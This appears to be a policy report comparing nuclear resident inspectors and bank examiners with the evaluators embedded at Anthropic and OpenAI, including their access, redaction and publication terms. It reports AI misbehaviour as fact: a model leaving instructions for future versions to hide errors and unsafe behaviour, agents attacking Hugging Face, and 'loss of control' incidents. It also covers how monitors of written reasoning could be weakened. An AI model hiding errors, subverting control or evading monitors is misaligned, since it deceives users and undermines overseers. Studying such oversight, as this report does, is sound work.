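The Commission approved the change in June 1977 and sent out the first 20 residents in 1978. The accident at the Three Mile Island plant in March 1979 sped up the program, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*, and by 1981 every operating site had a resident. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, supported the idea. But in *Placing Resident Inspectors at Nuclear Powerplant Sites* (1979), GAO advised the NRC to use residents to complement its regional inspectors, not replace them.

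### What a resident inspector does

Each nuclear plant has at least two resident inspectors. NRC's *Benchmarking*, a comparison with other agencies, counts 119 of them at 57 locations. The inspectors visit the control room, read the operators' logbook, watch tests and repairs, and check whether the company has fixed the problems it found. They also ask employees whether they have safety concerns, and employees can bring them allegations.

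Federal regulations require a plant's owner to give resident inspectors an office and the same immediate access to the plant as its own employees, subject to the usual security and radiation checks, so the owner can't limit them to a few chosen rooms. Apollo Research has weaker access rights at OpenAI, which selects the employees Apollo may interview.

A resident who finds a serious problem tells the plant's operators and her managers at the NRC, who decide whether to take enforcement action. She reports to a regional office, which can send specialists to help her. According to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC reorganization update* (2026), a 2026 reorganization will place the four remaining regional offices under a new chief inspector's office, while the reactor licensing office concentrates on licensing. This separation should make it harder for a manager who wants to approve a license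 quickly to discourage an awkward inspection.

Residents usually live near the plant, so the NRC also tries to keep some social distance between them and the plant's staff. According to NRC guidance, the agency discourages residents from joining social activities that involve plant employees and requires them to disclose any earlier relationships with staff or contractors.

### How long should an inspector stay?

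The NRC has changed its limit on how long a resident inspector may stay at one site several times. *Discussion of Resident Inspector Demographics and the Balance Between Expertise and Objectivity* (Callan, 1997) traces the early history. The NRC first set the limit at three years, then raised it to five in 1981, partly because high inflation and mortgage rates made moving expensive. In 1983 GAO objected that forced moves would drive out experienced inspectors. It noted that a resident typically needed one or two years to get to know a plant, so a three-year limit might leave only one year of fully proficient work.

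The NRC dropped its fixed limit on resident inspectors' time at one site in 1984 and brought back the five-year limit in 1988. It began moving to seven years in 1998, after a budget proposal to save $1.75 million by suspending moves for two years. In September 2025 the Commission raised the limit to ten years because it was struggling to fill the posts (Safford, 2025, *Staff Requirements*). Commissioner Hanson (2025) argued that compulsory moves made it harder to keep inspectors.

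These reasons are sensible, but they concern money and recruitment rather than whether an inspector is still objective after nine years. Callan wrote only that experience suggested the five-year limit had helped. The NRC found that none of the other agencies in its comparison was worried about objectivity, though that may be because they hadn't looked for the problem. At the Department of Energy, most of the equivalent staff stay at one facility for their whole career.

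Callan's staffing figures suggest that the limit mattered less than turnover. In November 1997, ordinary residents had been at their current site for an average of 1.36 years, and senior residents for 2.13. More than a fifth of the residents had left the program in the previous fiscal year. At many plants, the inspector was probably still learning how the place worked, which would have been a more common problem than a veteran inspector being too friendly with the company.

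An inspector can also get a fresh perspective without relocating. Residents at nuclear fuel facilities must spend at least one week a year inspecting another site, under a manual that the NRC (2026) revised when it extended the ten-year limit to them. A reviewer seconded to an AI company could do the same at another developer if both companies could protect their secrets. She might then realize that a practice she has come to accept is unusual.

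The NRC tracks whether residents get this kind of varied experience. *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activities in Calendar Year 2025* (Aird, 2026) gives this measure the worst rating, red. The NRC blamed a government shutdown and expected the rating to recover in 2026. Seven resident offices had also fallen below 90% of their planned staffing, though this was an improvement on earlier years.

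### The hole in the reactor at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio were repairing a cracked tube in the reactor's lid when the tube tipped over. Beside it they found a hole about the size of a pineapple. Leaking acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel, leaving only a thin inner lining that wasn't designed to hold the pressure. If the lining had burst and the backup systems had failed, the reactor core would probably have melted. The NRC later estimated that the lid could have lasted another 2 to 13 months.

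The corrosion had gone undetected for at least four years, even though the NRC had residents at the plant. They had seen plenty of evidence of a leak, as GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) describes:

- Until mid-1998 the reactor system lost at most about 0.06 gallons of water a minute from unidentified leaks. The rate then rose as high as 0.8. The owner, FirstEnergy, repaired a faulty valve in 1999, but the leak continued at 0.15 to 0.25 gallons a minute.
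- The building's air coolers had seldom needed cleaning before 1998. Workers had to clean acid deposits off them 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001.
- Acid clogged the radiation monitors hundreds of times, and their filters collected rust.
- In 2000, a FirstEnergy official said, he showed one of the residents a report with photographs of rust-colored acid deposits on the lid itself.

The resident didn't remember the photographs, but told GAO that he wouldn't have thought them significant at the time. He didn't know what rust and acid together might mean, and he assumed that FirstEnergy would clean the lid before restarting the reactor. FirstEnergy recorded that it had cleaned the lid, but it hadn't finished.

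The leak also stayed below the NRC's limit of one gallon a minute, so nobody pursued it aggressively. But even after the repair, it was at least two and a half times its old rate. Comparing the plant with its own past would have been more revealing than comparing it with the limit. An AI safety reviewer could likewise overlook a fourfold increase in a model's attempts to evade monitoring if the number stayed under the developer's threshold.

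Other people at the NRC might have understood what the residents were seeing. Tests had shown that leaking acid could eat away steel at about four inches a year, even when the leak was too small to measure, but the results were not widely known among the staff, according to NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report*. The residents told the regional office about conditions at the plant, but it sent no extra inspectors, and the manager supervising the relevant staff said he hadn't heard about the acid. A new rule in 2000 also kept minor issues out of inspection reports, so the leak no longer appeared in them.

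The NRC considered FirstEnergy a good performer, so it did fewer inspections and asked fewer questions. The task force concluded that the NRC, the plant and the industry could have prevented the damage. It faulted all three for not learning from earlier leaks, and the NRC for not putting together the information it had.

In spring 2001, inspections at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found dangerous cracks in the same kind of tube, and the NRC asked owners of similar reactors to inspect theirs by the end of the year. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until its next refueling shutdown, at the end of March 2002. The NRC drafted an order to close FirstEnergy's plant, then compromised on a mid-February shutdown.

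GAO found that decision hard to defend. The NRC had underestimated the risk of waiting, and even its estimate was above the level it normally accepted. The NRC (2004) complained that GAO's draft lacked balance and rejected recommendations to write guidance for shutdown decisions and to find new ways of spotting trouble early. But GAO and the NRC's task force largely agreed on why the inspections had failed.

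Visiting inspectors would not necessarily have done better. A corrosion specialist might have understood the photographs at once, but one who came for two days a month might never have seen them or noticed how often workers were cleaning the coolers. The residents had good access but lacked specialist support. A reviewer seconded to an AI company would likewise need a way to send puzzling observations to outside experts, even before she can show that the observations matter.

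### The inspection cuts of 2026

In March 2026 the NRC approved a 38% cut in routine inspection hours at operating reactors, which its staff called the most substantial change since the current oversight process began. Each plant keeps at least two resident inspectors, who will take over some work from regional specialists. *Staff Requirements* (Herrera, 2026) directs the staff to train them for it as needed. A 175-hour engineering inspection will take place every three years instead of every year.

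The argument for the cuts, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC adopts ROP updates* (2026), is that plants perform well and that some inspections took a lot of time but found little. But Davis-Besse also had a good reputation while its reactor lid was corroding. Some of the inspection hours may well have been wasted, but an inspection can also find little because the inspector doesn't recognize the problem. Fewer visits from the regions would also give specialists fewer chances to notice what a resident has missed.

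The NRC plans to assess the combined effect of these and other changes, and it can restore inspections if safety declines significantly. That would help with problems that build up visibly, but at Davis-Besse the usual performance measures looked fine until workers found the hole.

### Examiners inside the largest banks

Two federal agencies keep teams of examiners at the largest American banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks, and the Federal Reserve (the Fed) supervises the companies that own them. The Fed's regional Reserve Banks do most of this work, and the New York Fed covers several of the biggest companies. Examiners read internal reports, question managers and test whether the bank measures its risks properly. Their findings are confidential, so the public has more trouble judging their work than that of nuclear inspectors, whose reports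 are mostly public.

Even a large team of examiners can be in the wrong place. When JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on trades made in London in 2012, roughly 110 examiners from the two agencies were working at the bank, *The New York Times* reported. None of them sat in the office responsible for the trades. The Fed's inspector general later found that the New York Fed had planned to examine that office in 2008 and 2010 but had done neither examination. A reorganization in 2011 then replaced much of the team, and the New York Fed lost what those examiners knew about the office. Rotation can keep examiners independent, but here the turnover contributed to a known risk being overlooked.

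### The Beim report

After the 2008 financial crisis, the New York Fed's president, William Dudley, asked Columbia finance professor David Beim to find out why its supervisors had done so little to prevent the crisis. Beim interviewed about two dozen New York Fed officials and wrote *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* (2009). Many of them thought supervisors had been too deferential to the banks, and so less forceful in looking for problems and following up on them.

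One person told Beim that they saw capture set in within three weeks on the job. If that is typical, a limit of five or ten years comes far too late to prevent it. But one remark isn't enough to establish how quickly examiners change, and everyone Beim interviewed was looking back after a disaster.

Beim also found that staff inside the New York Fed were afraid to contradict their superiors and tended to find out what the boss thought before giving an opinion. A concern that passed through several layers of people seeking agreement could end up too weak to act on. Moving the examiners out of the banks wouldn't have fixed this, because the pressure came from their own employer. Beim recommended hiring people who would speak up and encouraging them to do so.

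### Carmen Segarra's recordings

The New York Fed did hire outspoken people afterwards, including Carmen Segarra, a lawyer who joined its team at the investment bank Goldman Sachs in late 2011. She concluded that Goldman had no adequate company-wide policy on conflicts of interest. Her superiors disagreed, and the New York Fed dismissed her in May 2012.

Segarra had secretly recorded about 46 hours of conversations. ProPublica and the radio program *This American Life* published extracts in September 2014. In one, her boss spends much of a 40-minute meeting trying to persuade her to change her conclusion about the policy. In others, examiners discuss a deal between Goldman and the Spanish bank Santander that a senior supervisor considered legal but "shady". The team planned to press Goldman about the deal but raised it gently with its executives. Afterwards, one examiner worried about discouraging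 Goldman from sharing such information.

The New York Fed rejected the allegations about its supervision and said it had fired Segarra solely because of her performance. A judge dismissed her lawsuit in 2014 on legal grounds, so no court decided whether she was right about Goldman's policy. The journalists chose which extracts to publish. A manager may also have good reasons for asking a new examiner to reconsider a finding.

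Whoever was right about Segarra, the discussion of the Santander deal shows examiners holding back because they wanted the bank to keep talking to them, even though the law entitled them to the information. A seconded AI reviewer with a weaker right to information would feel more pressure to hold back.

At a Senate hearing that November, Dudley said a supervisor was more like a fire warden than a police officer on the beat. The comparison is partly right, because an examiner does more good by preventing a problem than by punishing someone for it. But an examiner also has to be willing to shut down unsafe activity.

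### Slow action at Silicon Valley Bank

Supervisors of Silicon Valley Bank in California found many of its problems but didn't get them fixed before it failed on March 10, 2023, a day after customers withdrew more than $40 billion. The Fed's *Review of the Federal Reserve's Supervision and Regulation of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), led by its vice chair for supervision, Michael Barr, found that the bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks.

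The bank tripled in size between 2019 and 2021, and its supervisors were slow to recognize how vulnerable this had made it. In November 2021 they cited six weaknesses in how it would cope with a sudden loss of cash. In August 2022 they lowered its management rating and began preparing an enforcement action. In November 2022 they delivered a finding on how the bank managed the risk from rising interest rates, which turned out to be one of its main weaknesses, and they planned to lower its rating for that risk. The bank collapsed in March 2023, before they had lowered that rating or finished the enforcement action.

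The review blamed the bank's managers first, but also a change in the Fed's attitude. Staff described pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting. Barr had a reason to criticize policies he had inherited, and his predecessor, Randal Quarles, denied that they were responsible, so the cause of the delays is less certain than the fact that they happened.

Silicon Valley Bank was supervised by a team from the San Francisco Fed and wasn't one of the largest banks, which have large permanent teams on site. The case is therefore more useful as evidence about supervisors' willingness to act than about resident inspection. Greater access would probably have added to the list of 31 findings, but the bank needed deadlines, and its supervisors needed to know what they would do if it missed one.

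### The same bank under two kinds of examiner

Investigators chose to study these cases because they were all failures. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) offers better evidence about whether a reviewer's employer affects her judgment. Many smaller American banks have state licenses, and state and federal examiners take turns inspecting them on a schedule set in advance. Because a bank in trouble can't wait for the easier examiner, the researchers could compare how the two treated the same bank.

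Both kinds of examiner rate banks from 1, the best, to 5. Agarwal and colleagues found that federal examiners downgraded banks about twice as often as state examiners did. Banks also reported more bad loans and lower profits around federal inspections. States with a wider gap between federal and state ratings tended to have more bank failures. This suggests that state examiners' leniency did harm, although those states may have differed in other ways.

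State examiners seemed gentler partly because they worried more that a tough rating might hurt the local economy by leading a bank to lend less. A shortage of resources in some states may also have contributed. The researchers found no support for the theory that state examiners were hoping for jobs at the banks.

The study is a reason to look at what an AI reviewer's employer cares about as well as who pays it. A government agency responsible for promoting its country's AI industry might be lenient for honest reasons, as the state examiners apparently were. Such leniency would be easier to spot if two organizations took turns reviewing the same developer, as with the alternating inspections by the FAA and Boeing.

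### The missing comparison

Neither state nor federal examiners were based in these smaller banks, so the study can't show whether residence makes a reviewer better or worse. Nobody appears to have run a controlled comparison of resident and visiting inspectors in either industry. The NRC's trial in the 1970s came closest, but it involved two inspectors, and its main finding was that they used their time more efficiently. Short and colleagues found that factory auditors were more lenient on repeat visits, but those auditors weren't resident either.

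There are too few leading AI developers for a trial that assigns residents to half of them at random to give a clear answer. A smaller test would be possible inside one company. A visiting team could examine the same model and monitoring system as the seconded reviewers, without seeing their conclusions, and the two groups could then compare the faults they found. Faults that only the seconded reviewers found would show what they gained by working inside the company. If the visitors found faults that the seconded reviewers hadn't reported, the seconded reviewers' notes might show whether they had never noticed them or had stopped thinking them worth reporting.

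## What have Anthropic and OpenAI agreed with the evaluators working inside them?

Evaluators seconded to Anthropic and OpenAI depend on contracts for their access, so they can see, ask and publish only what the company has agreed to. Bank examiners and nuclear inspectors, by contrast, have a legal right to enter the companies they oversee. Anthropic and OpenAI made similar promises in September 2026, but the later terms differ between the two companies, and even between evaluators at the same company.

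### From promises to contracts

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow the pace at which AI models improve. Embedded evaluators were the first step in his plan, according to Clubic. He wanted them to be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said days later that assessors should have "editorial independence", as The Indian Express reports. OpenAI CEO Sam Altman also promised evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

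At the end of September, President Trump and leading AI executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that includes independent evaluation as one of four safety measures. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI all signed it, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The accord doesn't specify how to carry out the evaluations, so a company could comply on much weaker terms than those Amodei and Altman had described.

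Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. On November 16 OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside AI models. OpenAI said the agreements supported its commitments under the accord. thezvi notes that OpenAI didn't mention Altman's stronger promise, and suspects the company is backing away from it. OpenAI calls these agreements a first phase, so it could still keep the promise later.

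### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives the company's reasons for the arrangement. Anthropic wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. It would rather show this material to evaluators and have them tell the public their conclusions.

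Anthropic is setting up three tiers of evaluator, and METR is so far the only one in the top tier. CNA reports that six METR employees have office space, company hardware and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks, the dangers of a model acting against its developers' intentions.

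Customer data, legally privileged information and the models' architecture are off limits. According to Clubic, Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies and could leak it. Anthropic says it generally tries to share such details, after internal approval, when they really matter. But Anthropic decides when they matter, and METR may not know enough to ask for them. For example, a new architecture might let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, which would weaken any monitor that reads the written reasoning.

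The six also work apart from the rest of METR. Even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's material. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but a team member who sees something puzzling can't show it to most of the colleagues who might recognize it. The resident inspectors at Davis-Besse needed that kind of help from colleagues to understand the rust on the reactor lid.

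Evaluators in the middle tier receive less information than METR but have similar publication rights. They can publish without Anthropic's approval and publicly challenge any redactions it makes. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish.

SecureBio is in the lowest tier. It published a pilot review of Anthropic's previous risk report and is now reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August report. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freer publication rights afterwards, which gives SecureBio, the smaller organization, a reason to be tactful in its review.

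Anthropic told Reuters that it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators while they learn how its models work and the two sides get to know each other. The right of approval lets the company block an accurate report, and a right to comment would be enough to correct the mistake if a new evaluator misread a test.

Accenture was the first embedded evaluator that Anthropic announced. Despite its large contract, it has less access and narrower publication rights than METR for now. Its AI business, Faculty, will test Anthropic's models and try to make them misbehave. Anthropic is also in early discussions with Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents attacked in July.

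### Four assignments at OpenAI

OpenAI gave each of its four evaluators a different subject and different terms. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work within OpenAI for four months and look for subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the alignment or control of itself or its successors. OpenAI has already seen similar behavior from GPT-5.6 Sol, which began during training to leave instructions advising its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behavior from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

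Apollo will examine four claims:

- Training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
- Strong tests and red-teaming do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

Fixing the claims in advance makes it harder for OpenAI to shift attention to other claims if the results are bad. But Apollo's access covers only the agreed claims, models and periods, so its team may be unable to investigate a serious problem it notices elsewhere.

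METR will look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including any that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR can choose what to investigate within that run, query checkpoints and read monitoring records, according to terms quoted by thezvi. The two organizations have preliminarily agreed on a second assessment, which would test the monitors. OpenAI conceded in a footnote that the scope of METR's work would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed in October, Mother Jones reports.

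Transluce will evaluate OpenAI's alignment tests in a six-week pilot. Its conclusions could affect how much weight outsiders give to many other findings, because reassuring results mean little if the tests that produced them are poor. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027, but they haven't settled the details.

Goodfire's researchers will analyze the insides of models to monitor training runs and fix undesired behavior. OpenAI says its own researchers are the main audience for this work, although Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. thezvi compares this to contract work, which seems right. Goodfire may make OpenAI's models safer, but helping a company improve a model is a different job from telling the public whether it is safe. The work could still be valuable to other evaluators, who have had little chance to try white-box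 methods on closed models.

### The terms compared

METR's terms at Anthropic are the broadest. Those of Apollo and Transluce show how much two agreements with the same company can differ.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people | Staff whom OpenAI has approved |
| Period | Under way by mid-October 2026 | Four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
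| Premises and equipment | Office space and company hardware | A place inside OpenAI, with tools and computing | Temporary workspace, OpenAI's devices and computing |
| What they see | Internal systems, roughly as Anthropic's risk teams do | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant code, training data, rewards and monitoring | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected alignment tests, transcripts and safety case documents |
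| What is off limits | Customer data, legally privileged information, model architecture | Anything outside the agreed scope, or that OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual property reasons | Anything further, unless OpenAI grants a request |
| Who picks the staff they talk to | Anthropic encourages its staff to share information | OpenAI, though Apollo can suggest names | OpenAI |
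| Who sets the questions | METR controls its methods and criteria | Apollo works on four agreed claims | Transluce works on an agreed subject and can use some of its own tests |
| Who decides what to publish | METR, and Anthropic has no veto | Apollo, with limits on what employees tell it | Transluce, but nothing about internal-only models |
| What the company may redact | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavorable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |

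METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Transluce and its staff also take no payment for the pilot, though OpenAI covers computing costs.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most damaging limit in Transluce's agreement. Transluce will have access to at least one such model. If it found that OpenAI's tests had missed deception in that model, it couldn't tell the public, even though OpenAI's staff might be using the model every day. However, the full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone outside management will read them.

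Transluce can ask OpenAI for more access during the six weeks, and it will publish what it requested, what OpenAI declined and how that affected its conclusions. This is a useful protection against quiet obstruction, because a company may hesitate to refuse a reasonable request if the refusal will appear in the report.

### Apollo's attestation rule

Apollo can't publish information from its conversations with OpenAI's employees unless it can establish that information independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

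Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a fault in the scoring software rewarded a model for hiding its mistakes during one week of training. Apollo can check the training records for that week. If they show the fault, Apollo can report it without an attestation from OpenAI, although OpenAI may still ask for redactions. If the records don't cover that week, Apollo has to ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. If OpenAI refuses, readers will learn that it declined to attest to something, but they may not learn what.

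The rule has a sensible purpose, since the engineer might be wrong or know only part of the story, and readers could take a casual remark for the company's position. OpenAI may also worry about legal consequences. ITPro reports that California sued the company in the week of the announcement, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

But asking for an attestation reveals to OpenAI what someone has said. Since OpenAI selects the interviewees, it could often guess who said it. Employees will know this, so some may keep their doubts to themselves, particularly after the dismissals that two former employees link to their contacts with evaluators.

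If an employee who isn't on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they have a substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list and have a way to get statements from the company about things they learn informally. Neither provision would help an employee who wants to raise a concern without her managers knowing.

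The rule could have kept one finding about the Hugging Face attack from the public. The investigators were able to report a researcher's remark that OpenAI had trained its agents to collaborate in certain cases. Under Apollo's terms, they would have needed an attestation from OpenAI or other proof. A deadline for OpenAI's answer and a promise not to ask who made the remark would keep most of the rule's benefit and reduce its drawbacks.

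### The dispute over who controls the report

Promises made in September suggested that evaluators would have final control over their reports. Two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that, as late as October 5, both companies were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. By October 8, one of them said, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved on. The companies feared that evaluators would take secrets to rivals, and the parties discussed having employees watch the embedded teams.

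Both companies objected to parts of this account, which The Indian Express carried. Anthropic said the account didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. It said it had made clear, to evaluators it already knew, that they controlled their methods, their conclusions and what to publish. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. Its standard practice is to redact confidential information, and evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

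These statements don't necessarily contradict Reuters' sources, because a company can control a report without approving its text. Almost everything a seconded reviewer learns is confidential. If the company is allowed to remove any confidential fact, the reviewer may be able to state a conclusion but not publish the evidence for it. Reuters also saw a contract that bars evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

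The breadth of the redaction right therefore matters more than the absence of a veto. In October, Anthropic said it could require only "narrowly defined" redactions from METR. But METR reports that Anthropic had the right to redact "any non-public information" from the November study of how fast AI was accelerating the company's research. METR had begun that study in August, so the older, broader terms may have applied. METR's next report from inside Anthropic should show whether the narrower right makes a difference in practice.

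METR was free to tell readers about the redactions in November, but it found some of them hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove. A right to challenge redactions in public is less useful if the evaluator can't say enough about them for readers to judge the dispute.

Evaluators can also soften a report without any redaction. METR and Redwood Research changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report on the Hugging Face attack after feedback from OpenAI. They stood by their findings and said that nothing important to their conclusions had been removed apart from OpenAI's redactions. But they acknowledged that some of their drafting and editing decisions reflected a worry that developers might stop inviting evaluators in after serious incidents. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their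 privileged access "comes at a cost".

### How close is this to an employee's access?

METR's team at Anthropic is roughly comparable to employees. It has an employee's equipment, access to much the same systems as the risk teams, and colleagues who are free to talk to it. An employee on those teams might learn about the architecture more easily, but many employees of a large company can't see everything either.

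OpenAI's terms are much further from the promise. Transluce says its own access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow scopes, that only two of the four organizations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Staff often discuss a problem on Slack long before anyone writes a report about it. Von Arx said talking to employees also matters because they "help you find your blind spots".

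OpenAI has a reasonable reply to part of this criticism. It says its evaluators can use some of the same resources as its researchers, including checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, which is far more than an outside reviewer gets through an API. OpenAI spokesperson Gaby Raila told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that the company expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators over time.

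The companies also have real secrets to protect, and Anthropic defended its November redactions by saying the details could help other developers go faster. But both companies are seeking very high valuations ahead of possible stock market listings, so an outsider would find it hard to tell whether a redaction protects the public or the share price.

These reasons justify some limits better than others. The danger to rivals or the public from a published training method is a good reason to redact it, but a weaker reason for the company to choose which employees a screened evaluator may talk to in its own offices. Limits on Slack access are harder to judge, since Slack contains personal messages and secrets unrelated to the review. OpenAI could let evaluators search the channels of the teams they are reviewing, which would meet much of Von Arx's objection without opening all of Slack.

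Mother Jones, whose parent organization is suing OpenAI over copyright, argues that in a truly independent investigation, OpenAI wouldn't have the final say on much of what evaluators investigate or set different terms for each evaluator. Different terms can be sensible, because reviewing tests requires different material from reviewing a training run. OpenAI's final say is the more serious problem. OpenAI has agreed with Apollo not to withhold data simply because it is unfavorable, but Apollo could have trouble proving a breach if it never saw the data.

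### Can six people review a company of thousands?

Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs as saying of METR's team, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He would still rather have the arrangement than not, but he expects the team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal reports and training records while also designing its own tests. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security warmly welcomed the agreement and hopes it will become standard. Their views may be compatible, since Strand was praising the access and Krell was questioning how much six people could do with it.

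Simple arithmetic supports Krell. At a company with 3,000 employees, the six reviewers would need 500 working days, or about two years, to speak to everyone if each interviewed one person every working day and did nothing else. By then, most of the models they started with would be out of date. Anthropic compares its evaluators to resident bank examiners, though it admits the parallel isn't perfect. JPMorgan Chase had a far larger team of examiners, but none of them worked in the office responsible for the bank's 2012 trading losses.

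Apollo's six-person team has 24 person-months in total, or six for each of its four claims. That should be enough to test a good number of checkpoints and read a useful sample of training data, though the team can't prove that no model ever attempted subversion during internal use. In an earlier exercise at Anthropic, one METR researcher needed only three weeks to find weaknesses in the company's monitoring of its agents. AI agents can speed up the reading, but people have to check their work, as the investigators of the Hugging Face attack discovered.

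A small team has to rely on samples, so it matters who chooses them. If METR picks 30 engineers from across Anthropic and ten of them raise the same worry, the worry is probably widespread. Apollo learns much less if it hears no worries from 30 engineers picked by OpenAI, because the company may have chosen people who had none, and doubling Apollo's team wouldn't change that.

Krell wants Anthropic to add evaluators as its models become more capable. That would help, but few people can do this work, and the six at METR already have to work without most of their colleagues. In the meantime, a report should list what the team didn't have time to examine. METR has promised to describe the scope, access and other limitations of its work in its report, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

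### What the evaluators have published so far

METR was reviewing models with developers' cooperation long before these agreements, starting with GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023. SecureBio's pilot review of an Anthropic risk report also came before the October announcement. METR's early reviews show that companies will let outsiders test a model, but they provide little information about the new terms.

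METR's November study is the most substantial result of seconded review at Anthropic so far. It found that Anthropic had understated its own acceleration, which shows that a team inside the company can publish a conclusion the company might not have wanted. The study provides much weaker support for the promise of publication without editorial control, because readers can't see most of the evidence behind the conclusion.

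No evaluator had yet reported on its work at OpenAI when the company announced its program. Apollo plans to publish two reports, one on the incentives that training creates and another on evaluations, internal deployment and whether anyone could detect subversion. Apollo hadn't said when its four months would start. Transluce's six weeks should end around the middle of January 2027. Transluce's list of the requests OpenAI granted and refused will be some of the first evidence of whether the company is willing to widen access when an evaluator asks.

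## To whom should a seconded reviewer report, and what may they stop?

A seconded reviewer should report to an outside body that the developer can't replace. She should be able to halt a training run for a few days, but she shouldn't be the person who approves it. NASA is the most useful case for deciding how much authority to give her, because it lost a space shuttle while its safety staff depended on the program they were checking.

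### Nine terms and what they cost

Anthropic and OpenAI have negotiated separately with each evaluator. A standard contract would have to settle at least nine issues, and every protection it gave the reviewer would require someone to give something up.

| Term | A protective version | Failure it prevents | Cost it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment and removal | An outside body does both, and the developer can object only for a stated reason | The developer swaps a critic for someone friendlier | A poor reviewer is harder to get rid of |
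| Pay | The outside body pays a fixed salary | The reviewer softens a report to keep the work | Somebody has to raise and manage the money |
| Length of stay | A fixed term, with a successor already on site | The reviewer comes to think like the staff | Each newcomer needs months to learn the systems |
| Later employment | A ban on joining the developer for a year | The reviewer goes easy on a future employer | Fewer good people apply |
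| Access | The same systems as the company's own risk staff, with a written reason for each refusal | The developer shows only reassuring records | More people could leak secrets |
| Talks with staff | The reviewer chooses whom to see, without a manager present | Employees keep their doubts to themselves | The developer can't correct a misunderstanding on the spot |
| Urgent findings | A senior executive and the outside body hear the same day | A warning stops with a middle manager | False alarms take up senior people's time |
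| Redaction disputes | An arbiter reads the passage and rules by a deadline | The developer hides embarrassing evidence as a trade secret | One more person learns the secret |
| Power to delay | A short pause that only the outside body can extend | Training continues while people discuss the warning | Idle computers, and pressure on the reviewer |

The right to remove a reviewer matters more than the right to choose one. A company has less influence over a report if it picks the evaluator but can't dismiss it for two years than if it has no say in the choice but can cancel at a month's notice. A reader of the report by Wijk and colleagues complained on the forum LessWrong that METR and Redwood Research would get access to future incidents only if OpenAI wanted them back. The reader praised the investigators' work but thought OpenAI had gained the publicity of an independent investigation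 without the scrutiny. A fixed term would answer much of this complaint, as long as someone other than OpenAI chose the successor.

The outside body also needs its own money. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, make the first payment into the common fund they propose. This would be quick, but the Forum's members are the companies under review, so the Forum should give up control of the fund before anyone chooses an assessor. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC (2026) that independence also depends on whether an auditor's business will "dry up" after an unfavorable report.

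No length of stay is obviously best. The American nuclear regulator has tried limits ranging from three to ten years, but AI companies replace their models within months. Two reviewers with overlapping two-year terms would be a reasonable start, because each newcomer could spend a year beside someone who already knew the company.

A ban on later employment should cover only the company the reviewer reviewed. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC, and many of the other jobs that use their skills are at AI companies. If reviewers couldn't join any developer for several years, some of the best candidates would turn down the role. The narrower ban would still remove the most obvious reward for leniency.

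### What METR asked for in July and October

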